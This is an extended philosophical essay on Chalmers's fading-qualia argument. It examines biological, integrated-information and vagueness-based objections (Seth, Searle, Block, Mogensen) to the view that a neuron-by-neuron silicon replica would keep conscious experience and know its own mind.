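Seth doubts that a silicon isomorph is possible. If one did exist and was not alive, on his view it would have no experience, and isomorph coherence would be false. He doesn't say what it would be like to be a half-alive brain, so his view leaves general coherence open.

### Godfrey-Smith and Cao

Godfrey-Smith and Cao object to an earlier step in the argument. In a talk on animals and artificial systems, Godfrey-Smith (2023) said that nervous systems are special and that biological properties probably matter to consciousness. He said an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith argued in a 2016 paper that replacing living parts with non-living ones will inevitably change how a system works inside and how it behaves, because metabolism, electromagnetic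 fields and fine details of timing influence neural activity.

Cao's 2022 paper adds an evolutionary reason. Natural selection builds new functions on top of old ones, so over time the brain's parts come to depend on one another in ways no engineer would have planned. One example is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. Seth explains that a silicon substitute would have to detect it in more places than is feasible.

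If Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right, there is no Robot, and no silicon system that wrongly claims to have vivid experience, so they can accept coherence in every strength. But their arguments don't count against organizational invariance, because it is a conditional principle. A counterexample would have to be an isomorph whose experiences differ from ours, and evidence that silicon isomorphs can't exist is not evidence that one of them would lack experience. Mogensen therefore takes no stand on whether silicon isomorphs are possible, and attacks the conditional itself.

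How finely we describe the brain also matters. If metabolism affects which neurons fire, the description has to include those effects, and fewer materials can meet it. In the extreme case, only living neural tissue could meet it. Chalmers and a defender of a biological view would then agree about which systems are conscious and disagree only about why.

Seth objects that we can't learn much about our world by imagining things that its laws rule out. This is a reasonable objection to the second step of Chalmers's argument, which needs a series of isomorphs between the person and Robot, but it is unrelated to whether the argument begs the question.

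### A view that is not biological

Some people reject organizational invariance for non-biological reasons. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies experience with a kind of physical causal structure. Roughly, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another's states more than they would if we cut the system in two. Carbon and cells have no special status, so a silicon device with the right physical feedback loops could be conscious. But the theory's proponents deny that a conventional computer would become conscious by simulating a brain, even if it simulated every neuron, because its circuits have a very different causal structure from the brain's. Seth groups the theory with those that emphasize a system's dynamics over its computations.

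This matters most for Chalmers's extreme case, in which a single homunculus keeps written records. Integrated information theory implies that this system doesn't share the person's experience, because the physical interactions among the neurons are gone. Whether chips wired together like neurons would share it depends on how the chips work inside.

The theory may also offer a reply to Chalmers's objection to sudden loss. It holds that among overlapping sets of parts, only the most integrated one is conscious. A small change could make a different set the most integrated, and experience could then change abruptly. This break would follow from a general rule, so it would be less arbitrary than the one Chalmers describes.

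The table assumes a functional account of judgment except where it says otherwise.

| View | Does it allow a silicon isomorph? | Would the isomorph be conscious? | Coherence its holders must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes, at least for the sake of argument | Only if silicon has the brain's causal powers | Isomorph coherence, or none if Robot makes no real judgments |
| Block | He doubts that a strict one is possible | Open; not if the brain's own mechanisms are necessary and the chips lack them | Isomorph coherence if the answer is no; general coherence too, given his theory of perception |
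| Seth | Doubtful | Only if it is in some sense alive | Isomorph coherence, if a non-living isomorph is possible |
| Godfrey-Smith and Cao | Probably not | The question doesn't arise | None |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | It depends on the physical causal structure; not if a conventional computer simulates the brain | Isomorph coherence |

Nobody in the table has to deny human coherence, although Block comes closest because he thinks ordinary people may have some experiences they can't access. They usually deny isomorph coherence instead. This doesn't weaken their position, since an argument from isomorph coherence would be circular anyway.

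In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel gives probably the best reason to think that biological views lose more than this. He divides these views into two kinds. On the first, which he suggests Godfrey-Smith holds, computers can't achieve some broad function or behaviour that consciousness requires. On the second, which is how he reads Searle, a computer could match a conscious animal in all such respects and still lack consciousness because of its low-level workings. He thinks Block explores both. Schwitzgebel objects that the second kind of view takes consciousness out of psychology. On such a view, two systems could learn, plan, cooperate and describe themselves equally well even though only one felt anything, and he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes this.

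That may be so, but his objection compares two complete systems, such as the person at the game and Robot. The claim that a system without experience could do everything a conscious one does is a surprising one about what consciousness is for. It doesn't imply that a conscious being could be badly wrong about its own experience.

### Mogensen's first model

Mogensen describes a biological view that makes this separation explicit. Suppose the experience of watching the game is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, in which widely distributed groups of neurons together represent a single scene. He takes the idea of such a pattern from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who sees no reason why a simulation of it couldn't be conscious. Mogensen's imagined theorist adds that the pattern must consist of neural activity, and that any clearly different experience would be a clearly different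 whole-brain pattern.

As chips replace the neurons, each chip sends the signals its neuron would have sent. The material changes but the overall pattern of activity stays the same, so the system never moves from the pattern for bright red to the pattern for faded pink. The pattern is clearly brain activity at the start and clearly not by the end. Somewhere in between, it is indeterminate whether the pattern is brain activity, because our idea of a brain doesn't settle how much of the working matter has to be neural.

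Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is definitely never a bronze of Plato. Similarly, halfway along the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has the vivid experience of the game, but determinate that he has no other experience. So it is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all.

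Supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness, makes this more exact. On this theory, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the acceptable minimums for counting something as a brain are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% neural matter.

| Neural share | Cut-offs on which it is a brain | Has the vivid experience? | Has a fainter experience? |
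|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (person) | 5 of 5 | yes | no |
| 80% | 5 of 5 | yes | no |
| 50% (Joe) | 3 of 5 | indeterminate | no |
| 35% | 1 of 5 | indeterminate | no |
| 20% | 0 of 5 | no | no |
| 0% (Robot) | 0 of 5 | no | no |

For any particular pair of neighbours, the sentence "this system has the vivid experience and the next one doesn't" is true on at most one cut-off, so it is never simply true. In this sense no replacement makes the experience disappear. As the replacements continue, the system counts as a brain on fewer cut-offs. On some versions of the theory, this makes it less and less true that the system is conscious, but there is no stage at which the colours look dim.

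General coherence is true on all five cut-offs, so it is true. Wherever we draw the line, the systems above it have the vivid experience they claim to have, and the systems below it have no experience to be wrong about. The functional account of judgment also still holds, and Robot still feels nothing. So someone can hold a biological view, accept that silicon isomorphs are possible, and agree with Chalmers about how well conscious beings know their own experience.

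If a biological view is compatible with general coherence, then general coherence isn't just a restated denial of biological views, and the shortcut we began with fails. That helps Chalmers, but it also means he can't refute the view by appealing to general coherence.

Joe might still seem mistaken, since he may insist that he is definitely conscious when he is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Mogensen replies that Chalmers bases his premise on what we have observed of conscious beings. We have no uncontroversial examples of borderline consciousness, so we can't infer from observation what a borderline subject would believe. Chalmers already allows Robot to make false claims for the sake of the argument, and Mogensen sees no reason to object more strongly to Joe's.

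Supervaluationism has the awkward consequence that there is a last system with the experience, even though no particular system can truly be called the last. This follows because a sentence is true if it is true on every cut-off, and on every cut-off some system is the last. On any one cut-off, the series looks like the world in which experience stays rich and then vanishes at a single step. Anyone who finds that implausible may feel that the model has only spread the implausibility across the cut-offs.

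### Mogensen's second model

Epistemicists deny that vagueness leaves anything unsettled. They think there is an exact point at which a heap stops being a heap, but we can't find out where it is. If so, replacing one particular neuron would turn a brain into something else and end vivid experience. Chalmers thinks such a sudden loss would be a brute break in the laws of nature, while Mogensen defends it with an analogy.

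He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks in pencil, again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter down the page until there is no sentence left, but every sentence before that point still describes the socks as bright yellow. The marks on the paper are the vehicle, and their meaning is the content. The vehicle degrades gradually, while the content stays the same until there is no longer a vehicle to carry it.

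Experience may work in the same way. As chips replace neurons, the neural state that represents the uniforms degrades as a vehicle, but it still represents them as bright red. Joe is then right when he says they look bright to him. Mogensen thinks it is hardly surprising that Joe doesn't notice the weakness of the vehicle, because we mostly introspect the content of an experience. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you usually end up attending to the blue of the sky.

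The analogy shows that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect without anything mysterious happening, but not that experience behaves like pencil marks. We understand why there is no sentence without marks, whereas nobody has explained why neural material should be necessary for an experience with a certain content. Still, Chalmers objected that a sudden loss would be unlike anything else in nature, and Mogensen has described something fairly similar.

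He prefers this to another recent defence of sudden loss. Sebastián and Martínez (2024) suggest that vividness might obey a nonlinear equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

H is the vividness of experience, and L depends on the number of active neurons. Vividness can stay steady at a positive value only if L + H² − H⁴ = 0. When L is −0.25, the only positive solution is H ≈ 0.71. Below that value of L, there is no positive solution, and vividness drops towards 0. So at that point, losing one more neuron could eventually extinguish a fairly vivid experience.

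Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He also points out that H still changes continuously over time, and that we can't say whether the fall is fast or slow without further assumptions. The equation also doesn't fully avoid Joe, because vividness passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, so the person would briefly have faint experiences while claiming that they were vivid.

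### What the models cost

The first model requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find hard to accept. It may be unclear whether a man is bald, but it seems that there must either be something it is like to be him or not. Mogensen replies that there are few explicit arguments for this intuition and that those few face significant challenges. Evolution is also evidence against the intuition. Human beings descend from single-celled organisms through billions of years of small changes, and it would be incredible if consciousness had begun with just one of them. If there are no borderline cases and no such sudden beginning, it seems that either everything is conscious or nothing is.

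He adds that in this debate the assumption that consciousness has sharp boundaries is "close to question-begging". What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so someone who thinks that consciousness is a kind of brain activity has good reason to expect consciousness to be vague too, at least if vagueness leaves some questions unsettled. An opponent who insists on sharp boundaries rejects a consequence of her view without giving her a reason to do the same.

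The remark is partly persuasive. A philosopher might believe in sharp boundaries because he can't conceive of a half-present feeling. That reason doesn't depend on any view about silicon, so he would not be begging the question in general. But a person who is undecided about biological views would also be undecided about whether consciousness is vague, and his intuition might not persuade her. Mogensen also points out that almost every mainstream theory of the physical basis of consciousness faces the same vagueness. If assuming sharp boundaries begs the question against biological views, it probably does so against most of their rivals as well.

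The other drawback is that Mogensen needs what he calls neural holism. Suppose chips replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others. We might expect the person to lose only his visual experience. He would then be conscious but wrong about whether he could see, and Chalmers's objection would apply again. To avoid this, Mogensen has to hold that the parts of the whole-brain pattern that encode sounds or pains produce experiences only as parts of a whole pattern of brain activity. The person then has his entire original experience, including vision, if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it otherwise.

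When an injury causes blindness by destroying the visual areas, the rest of the brain forms a pattern that lacks visual information, and the person has an experience without vision. In the replacement case, the chips still supply the visual information, so the whole represents the same scene as before.

If the visual neurons make up a fifth of the pattern, then on the invented cut-offs above the system is still clearly a brain after they are all replaced. On this view, the person therefore sees vivid red even though only silicon encodes it. Defenders of biological views who think red looks as it does because of the chemistry in the visual areas can't accept this.

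Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience at a given moment are conscious only because they belong to the whole experience. One argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains why everything you feel at once seems to belong to a single experience. But as Mogensen acknowledges, a critic can reject holism without begging the question, because holism is independent of whether consciousness is biological.

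Searle and Block, the two best-known defenders of biological views, would each have to give up a view he holds to adopt the first model. Searle describes consciousness as a unified field, which suits holism, but Mogensen lists him among those who deny that there are borderline cases. Block can't use neural holism because, on his theory of perception, experience is built out of local parts.

Chalmers cannot easily exploit this, because he accepts phenomenal holism himself, with some caveats. A defender of his argument who rejected holism because of local theories like Lamme's would face a different problem. If local activity in the visual areas is enough for visual experience, some of that experience may never be available for report, even in a healthy person, and general coherence becomes doubtful for reasons unrelated to silicon. Geoffrey Lee's argument against holism doesn't rely on a local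 theory, so it might avoid this problem, although Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

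## Could experience shrink while speech and action stay the same?

On Mogensen's models, Joe makes no error because his experience never becomes faint. Searle's patient suggests another possibility, that experience fades and the patient's beliefs change with it while his speech and actions stay the same. If that could happen to an isomorph, Joe could have faint experiences without being wrong about them, and general coherence would not count against him.

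### Searle's patients

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight comes back. As the deterioration spreads, they add more chips, until your skull contains only silicon. Searle describes several possible outcomes.

Your mental life might continue exactly as before. In that case, the chips give the right output for each input and also cause the thoughts and experiences that normally come in between.

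Your experience might shrink while your outward behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to shout that you are going totally blind, but you hear your own voice say, outside your control, that you see a red object. By the end you have no conscious experience, and nobody around you can tell.

Or your mind might stay intact while your body slowly stops responding. You hear the doctors conclude that you are brain dead and might as well be unplugged, and you can't object. Searle notes that this can happen without silicon, since patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves outside the brain, may be completely paralysed but fully conscious.

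Searle presents these outcomes as logical possibilities that we can't exclude by reasoning alone, not as predictions. He thinks it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, so he doesn't expect the happy outcome. He uses the stories to argue that there is no conceptual link between conscious states and behaviour. Most of the philosophers he is criticizing accept such a link, and also accept that brains cause conscious states. Searle adds that a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to move the body, so either could exist without the other. If he is right, the link doesn't hold. The patient whose voice carries on illustrates that behaviour isn't sufficient for a mind, and the paralysed patient illustrates that it isn't necessary.

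Another story in the same chapter makes a similar point. Engineers build conscious robots for a production line because these robots can make finer discriminations than the earlier, cruder machines. But the robots are miserable, so the engineers look for hardware that could replace them and do the same work without consciousness. Searle finds nothing incoherent in this project.

Chalmers can accept nearly all of this, because he is asking what the laws of nature permit, not what is logically possible. He is also asking about internal organization, whereas Searle's stories are about behaviour. Searle concludes that behaviour, functional role and causal relations are all irrelevant to the existence of conscious states, but his stories support only the part about behaviour. In the story where the patient's voice carries on, the chips duplicate "certain input-output functions of the brain", but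 they need not copy the brain's internal pattern of causes.

To explain how the patient's experience could shrink, Searle supposes that consciousness depends on specific regions, perhaps the reticular formation in the brainstem. These regions deteriorate while the chips take over the input-output work of the whole nervous system, so the remaining neurons don't work normally. Some of them might stop receiving visual signals and produce the thought that he is going blind, while the chips bypass them and control his mouth. Such a patient could well be horrified. But his brain would no longer be organized like a seeing person's, so he wouldn't be a functional isomorph, and his case would have no bearing on organizational invariance. Chalmers dismisses the paralysed patient for this reason in a footnote, and he could have dismissed this version of the horrified patient for the same reason.

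It is harder to say whether the story could be true of Joe. His remaining neurons are healthy, and the state of every neuron and chip in him corresponds to that of a neuron in the person at the basketball game.

### No room for a new thought

Chalmers replies that there is "no room" in such a system for new beliefs. The person at the game is thinking "Nice basketball game". For Searle's story to be true of Joe, Joe would have to think something like "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!", feel amazed, and want to cry out. Chalmers gives two reasons for ruling this out. He does not separate them, but they depend on different premises, and only one should worry Searle.

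One reason is that a system's beliefs have to be reflected in how it functions, in its behaviour or at least in some internal process. Since Joe functions exactly as the person does, he can't have beliefs that she lacks. Chalmers thinks only a very strong kind of dualist would disagree.

The qualification about behaviour is needed because, as Searle points out, most beliefs and desires never lead to any action. He believes that the sun is 94 million miles away and would like to be a billionaire, but he can't think of anything he does that either explains. So Searle's story can't be faulted just because the patient's beliefs have no effect on what the patient says.

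But "functioning" is ambiguous. If it covers everything that physically goes on in a system, the premise is that two systems can't differ in their beliefs without differing physically. Searle agrees with that, since he holds that neurophysiological facts are always causally sufficient for the mental facts. But Joe does differ physically from the person, because half his brain is silicon, and the premise doesn't rule out that this difference could give him new beliefs.

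Alternatively, "functioning" might mean functional organization. The premise then does rule out new beliefs, because Joe's organization is the same as the person's. But the premise is now just the functional account of judgment, which someone can reject without being a strong dualist if they think the material of the brain matters for belief as well as for experience.

So the argument from functioning either fails or assumes a functional account of judgment. That account doesn't imply anything about experience, so assuming it isn't the same as assuming the conclusion. Searle reports that many functionalists admit they can't account for consciousness but think this doesn't matter for their theory of belief and desire. A listener who is undecided about silicon experience may already accept their theory of belief, and Chalmers doesn't beg the question against her by relying on it. Searle doesn't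 accept that theory, so Chalmers needs a different argument against him.

Chalmers says the alternative would be capricious, because the rules connecting thoughts with brains would be bizarre if the same organization produced the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. This is a fair complaint about a rule on which silicon produces a different thought, but it doesn't apply to a rule on which silicon produces no thought at all. Someone who doubts that silicon has mental powers would prefer the second rule.

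### The surviving neurons

The other reason is that nothing in Joe could realize the thought that he can't see. He contains only neurons and chips. His neurons are a subset of those that support the person's usual beliefs, and they fire just as they would in her. The chips don't produce thoughts, at least on Searle's description of the case. Chalmers says the new thought would take a "remarkable, magical interaction effect" between neurons and silicon, and one that made no difference to any processing.

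This argument doesn't depend on functionalism. Someone could accept every step while believing that only living neurons can think, and that a perfect silicon copy of a brain would therefore have no thoughts. That belief even makes the argument easier, because it rules out the possibility that the chips are having the thought.

Searle also accepts the principle that the same neural activity comes with the same thoughts. Besides his dog's behaviour, he cites two reasons for being convinced that it has experiences: its eyes, ears and skin are relevantly like his own, and the same causes have the same effects and similar causes have similar effects. Joe's remaining neurons are much more like the person's than a dog's are. If the person's neurons cause her to enjoy the game, it is hard for Searle to explain why Joe's should cause Joe to despair.

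Chalmers makes a similar point in his companion argument about switching between a neural circuit and a silicon one. He says that even if we dispute the functional account of judgment, it is extremely implausible that replacing a circuit with an equivalent one could add the judgment that one's experience has just changed.

A further difficulty is that the new belief Searle's patient forms is true. When someone goes blind in the ordinary way, we can explain how he knows, because damage to his eyes or visual cortex changes the signals that reach the rest of his brain. None of these signals change in Joe, so if his neurons produced the belief that his sight was failing, its truth would be a coincidence.

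### Could the chips change what the neurons mean?

A defender of Searle might answer that a group of neurons doesn't have a thought by itself. What it contributes depends on the rest of the brain, and the rest of Joe's brain has changed. The same word in a coded telegram can mean "buy" in one codebook and "sell" in another. Perhaps the chips change what the activity of the surviving neurons means without changing the activity itself.

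In some well-known cases, the content of a belief does depend on the believer's surroundings. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, discusses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the oceans and lakes is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. Oscar on Earth and his functional duplicate on Twin Earth both say "water is wet", but they seem to have different beliefs, because each is talking about the liquid around him.

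Searle can't make much use of this, since he denies that the content of a thought ever depends on relations to objects outside the mind. If the chips have no mental powers, they are presumably outside Joe's mind even though they are inside his skull.

He does think that thoughts depend on one another. To want a good meal at a local restaurant, you need many other beliefs and desires, which he calls the Network. So replacing neurons in one part of Joe's brain might affect what neurons elsewhere can contribute, but the effect would be a loss. If the chips have replaced neurons that sustained much of Joe's Network, he may no longer be able to think that the game is good. He won't be able to think that he is going blind either, because that thought also needs a Network, including beliefs about eyes and how things looked before.

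Mogensen's neural holism doesn't support Searle's description of the patient either. On that view, the chips can eventually remove a system's original experience, but they never give it a different one, so Joe doesn't become a horrified spectator.

Someone could still insist that the remaining neurons have a new effect once their neighbours are gone, just as a person leaning against a door falls through when someone leaning against the other side leaves. But the person who falls moves differently, while Joe's remaining neurons behave as they did before. They would have to produce a sequence of new thoughts, in which Joe hears his voice, is astonished, tries to shout and finds that he can't, while going through the same states as the neurons of someone enjoying basketball. Searle can say that this is logically possible, which is all he claimed, but there is very little reason to think it would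 actually happen to Joe.

### What Joe believes if function fixes belief

Even if Joe isn't horrified, he might not believe his experience is vivid. The argument from the surviving neurons rules out new thoughts, but he could have lost some of his old ones. To know whether he has, we need to know what a belief is.

On the functional account of judgment, a person whose neurons are replaced keeps all his judgments about his experience even as the experience shrinks, so he is massively mistaken, as Chalmers says. As Mogensen explains, he can't notice his mistake if noticing requires cognitive processing that depends on functional organization.

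### What Joe believes if belief depends on consciousness

Searle has a detailed alternative to the functional account. When we say that a lawn is thirsty, we mean only that it is in a condition in which we would be thirsty. He thinks we speak the same way when we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Nothing mental is going on in either, so Searle needs to say what distinguishes real beliefs and desires from these cases.

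Searle answers that a real mental state presents its object in a particular way, which he calls the state's aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H2O, perhaps because he knows no chemistry. The man's behaviour doesn't settle which he wants, since anything he does to get water is also something he does to get H2O.

He then considers a man in a dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Only neural processes are going on in the man's brain at that moment, and according to Searle, no purely neural description of them amounts to an aspectual shape. He infers that one of these neural states is a belief about Denver because it can cause a conscious thought with the right shape. He concludes that all unconscious beliefs and desires are accessible to consciousness in principle, even if repression or brain damage blocks them in practice. He calls this the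 connection principle.

If the principle is true, a being that can't be conscious has no beliefs. Ned Block objected that a zombie, which behaves like us without being conscious, could surely have beliefs and desires. Searle replied that nothing would make it true that a water-seeking zombie wanted water rather than H2O, or that by "rabbit" it meant a rabbit rather than a stage in a rabbit's life. We could program it to say that it wanted water and not H2O, but the same problem would arise for what it meant by those words.

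Searle's argument for the connection principle is about sleep, repression and the meaning of words, not silicon. Not everyone will accept its premise that neural facts leave aspectual shape open, but it gives him a reason, independent of his view of Robot, to reject the functional account of judgment.

On this account, Robot has no beliefs, so it can't be mistaken. Joe is a harder case because he is conscious. His words about the bright uniforms express a belief only if the state that produces them can cause a conscious thought with the same content. Whether it can depends on which neurons the chips have replaced.

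Suppose the surgeons first replace the neurons Joe uses to form judgments about his experience. We are assuming that the chips can't cause conscious thoughts. Joe still exclaims about the uniforms, but his words no longer express a judgment. He may still experience some colour without having any opinion about it.

Chalmers might object that conscious beings can at least form reasonable judgments about their experiences. But he limits this claim to beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication", and if Joe can no longer make such judgments, he may have lost that sophistication too. Joe would then be rather like an animal that sees colours but doesn't think about seeing them. His fluent talk about what he sees would be very odd, but he wouldn't be mistaken about his experiences, because he would make no judgments about them.

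Suppose the surgeons start with the visual areas and leave the judging neurons alone. Those neurons are alive, can cause conscious thoughts, and work as they do in the person at the game. By Searle's rule about causes and effects, Joe should consciously think that he is seeing bright red. But if visual experience needs living tissue in the visual areas, he is wrong. So the connection principle doesn't guarantee that Joe avoids error. Chalmers can choose the order of replacement, and he needs only one series that leads to an implausible result.

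Searle could reply that there is no separate set of judging neurons for the surgeons to spare, or that consciously thinking about a colour also requires living visual neurons. Judgment and experience might then decline together. This would fit his view that we experience our conscious beliefs and desires, such as a desire for a cold beer on a hot day. If these thoughts are part of experience, they should fade with the rest of it.

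But a faint thought can still be false. If Joe faintly thinks that the uniforms are dazzling while experiencing pale pink, he is wrong about his experience. He avoids this error only if the replacement removes the content of his thoughts as well as their intensity.

### What Joe believes if experience is part of belief

Chalmers's later work suggests another account of what Joe believes. He argues that some beliefs about experience partly consist of the experience they are about. He uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen colour. When she sees something red, she attends to the new quality, forms a concept of it, and believes that her experience has that quality.

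Chalmers then adds Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary but experiences green where Mary experiences red. She also forms a concept, but of the green quality. Each woman's new belief rules out the possibility that tomatoes cause the quality the other experiences. So they have different beliefs despite having the same functional organization. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the quality of the experience helps determine the content of the belief.

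The case differs from Twin Earth because Mary and Inverted Mary remain functional duplicates even after each has learned what seeing a tomato is like. Before Oscar and his duplicate learn any chemistry, they think of water in the same way, and neither can rule out that the liquid in his glass is XYZ. Once they learn what it is made of, they stop being functional duplicates.

In the 2003 paper, Chalmers is concerned with what we can coherently conceive, and he doesn't claim that the laws of nature allow Inverted Mary to exist. Organizational invariance would rule her out in the actual world. But the argument about Joe starts by supposing that organizational invariance is false. If functional duplicates can then differ in experience, the 2003 account implies that they can also differ in some beliefs, so the functional account of judgment has exceptions.

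These exceptions don't cover Searle's patient. For each of Mary's beliefs, Inverted Mary has a corresponding belief with a different quality, and when Mary is calm, Inverted Mary isn't amazed. Chalmers had already made a similar distinction in 1995. He said it might just seem plausible that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue, but that the change of beliefs in Searle's story was "of a different order of magnitude".

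If Joe attends to the faded pink and forms a belief as Mary does, his belief is about faded pink, and it is true. But he can also think about his experience using other concepts. Chalmers distinguishes several, and they give different results in Joe's case.

| Concept | What it picks out | Joe's belief that he is having such an experience |
|---|---|---|
| Community concept of red experience | The quality that red things normally cause in people around him | False |
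| Individual concept of red experience | The quality that red things normally cause in him | True if he has always been like this; false if his experience has only just faded |
| Demonstrative concept | Whatever quality he is attending to | True, but it tells him very little |
| Pure concept | A particular quality, which he conceives of through having it | True, because he forms the concept from the faded pink itself |

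So if Joe has always had faint experiences, he is right about more than Chalmers's description suggests. He might even be right that the red is vivid, if he uses "vivid" for the strongest colour experiences he normally has.

Joe will still be wrong about differences between his experiences. Chalmers mentions the thought "that quality differs from that quality", which you might have while attending to different parts of your visual field. The qualities don't determine what "differs" means. If two shades look the same to Joe, but he judges that they look different because the person makes that judgment, he is mistaken. This argument requires a functional account only of judgments of difference.

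Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person can see twelve shades of red in the crowd. The shades form 66 pairs, and she correctly judges that the two in each pair look different. If Joe's experience merges the twelve shades into three groups of four, each group contains six pairs that look alike, so he is wrong about 18 of the 66 pairs. If it merges them into two groups of six, he is wrong about 30. If all twelve look alike, he is wrong about all 66.

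On this account, Joe is therefore not wrong about everything, and early in the series he may be wrong about very little. But unless all the distinctions disappear at once, which would be another sudden loss, some later system will be wrong about a large share of them.

### Cuda's argument against Searle

Ten years before Chalmers's paper, Cuda (1985) used gradual replacement against Searle directly. Cuda is addressing physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because they think it attributes conscious states to the wrong things, such as brain simulators made of water pipes. He says he isn't arguing that functionalism is true, and he leaves dualist criticisms of it aside.

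He imagines many homunculi who know a great deal about neurophysiology. Each has a tiny device that can read and change the state of a neuron. The homunculi replace the neurons of a man called Fred one at a time, until none of his brain is left.

Cuda's chosen opponents already accept that Fred's mental states depend on what is physically going on. This assumption isn't a form of functionalism, so Cuda can use it without begging the question against them. Chalmers can't assume the same about experience in general, because he wants dualists to be able to accept his conclusion.

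The assumption also fits well with the argument about surviving neurons. If the homunculi work properly, Fred's remaining neurons behave as they always did. A physicalist who thinks the homunculi can't have Fred's thoughts for him will find it hard to say what could realize a new thought, such as the thought that he is disappearing.

But physicalism doesn't settle whether Fred keeps his old thoughts and experiences. A homunculus with a device is physically very different from a neuron, so a physicalist can allow that replacing Fred's neurons with homunculi makes his experience fade. He might then wrongly judge that his experience is still vivid, or he might lose that judgment too and say the words without believing them. To use Fred against Searle, we need a reason beyond physicalism to think that someone whose brain is half homunculi would still know what he was feeling.

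## Is the half-replaced person rational and unimpaired?

Chalmers expects someone like Joe to know what he is feeling because nothing seems to be wrong with him. If Joe believes what he says, he has false beliefs about how bright the uniforms look to him. Chalmers attributes people's large mistakes about their own experience to distraction, irrationality or damage. But Joe is paying attention, reasons as well as the person at the basketball game, and "is suffering from no functional pathology". Chalmers's evidence for this last claim is that Joe is, by hypothesis, functionally identical to a healthy person.

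The argument works only if Joe counts as unimpaired and it is implausible that an unimpaired conscious being could be so wrong about its experience. A standard of health can easily meet one of these conditions but not the other. For example, if a being counts as unimpaired only when its judgments about its experience are accurate, then unimpaired beings are right about their experience by definition, but Joe isn't unimpaired.

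### Block's charge

In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block distinguishes two senses of "functional pathology". In the first, normal functioning includes the link between experience and judgment. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that she is seeing something pink. Joe has the experience of pink but judges that he is seeing bright red, and he would deny seeing pink if anyone suggested it, so in this sense he has a serious pathology. The second sense ignores what his states feel like and considers only their causes and effects. In this sense he is normal, because his states have the same causes and effects as the corresponding states of the person at the game.

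Both descriptions are true of Joe, and Block sees no theory-neutral reason to treat the second as the standard of health. Functionalism would provide a reason, but the argument is supposed to support functionalism.

Chalmers can stipulate that "unimpaired" means "having the functional organization of a healthy person" without begging the question. But he also needs a reason to claim that unimpaired beings judge accurately. Every healthy person we have met has both a healthy organization and a living brain, so we can't tell from healthy people alone which of the two keeps their judgments accurate. If Chalmers credits the organization because he thinks experience depends on nothing else, he begs the question, as Block says. However, Block hasn't shown that Chalmers could have no other reason for crediting it.

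Block also considers replacing the phrase with a list of conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception. Joe has none of the familiar ones. Block replies that the list would have to end with "other conditions that make introspection unreliable", and that leaving out Joe's condition would beg the question again. He also thinks a list drawn from everyday life is a poor substitute for studying the mechanisms, because most of us never see some of the most dramatic failures.

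Block's example is anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which patients paralysed on one side of the body don't recognize their paralysis. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise the paralysed arm, he may say that it is moving even though he can see that it isn't. Block cites research suggesting that these patients are probably not hallucinating the movement. People with anosognosia may deny one disability while complaining about others, so their judgment can fail on one subject without failing on others.

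The example has limits, some of which Block points out. In the videos he has watched, nobody asks the patients the relevant question, whether they have an experience of the arm moving. The patients are also irrational in a practical way, since they fall over when they try to walk on a leg they don't know is paralysed. And because their brains are damaged, their cases can't show that someone with normal functional organization could make such a mistake. Block replies that reasoning, evaluating and deciding don't require contact with experience, so they could go on as usual in a person whose judgments had lost that contact.

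### Organization, evolution and reasoning

If "unimpaired" means having the same functional organization as a healthy person, Joe is unimpaired by construction. This is a sensible standard for many parts of the body. A mechanical heart valve, for example, works properly if it keeps blood flowing in one direction, whatever it is made of. But the job of introspection is to let us know what our experience is like. Whether Joe's introspection does that job depends on whether his experience goes along with its usual causes and effects, which is the point in dispute. So this standard favours Chalmers, and it gives an undecided person no reason to think that whoever meets it will be right about his own experience.

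An evolutionary standard seems to favour biological views. It counts a system as unimpaired if its parts do what they evolved to do, and chips didn't evolve. Someone might reply that a chip inherits the function of the neuron it replaces, as a new caretaker inherits the duties of the old one. Michael Tye, in his own version of the replacement argument, relies on the claim that replacement preserves the system's evolutionary history. This reply wouldn't help with a Joe whom engineers had assembled from scratch, and Chalmers's series allows for one.

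Even if the chips inherit a function, whether Joe is impaired depends on what introspection evolved to do. If it evolved to make our judgments match our experiences, it isn't doing that in Joe, so he is impaired. If it evolved to produce useful behaviour, such as asking for help when we are hurt, it works as well in Joe as in anyone. But a capacity can be useful without being accurate. Block discusses Christopher Peacocke's hypothetical animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The mistake makes the animal run sooner, so natural selection could favour it. The animal's eyesight would then be systematically wrong even while working as it should.

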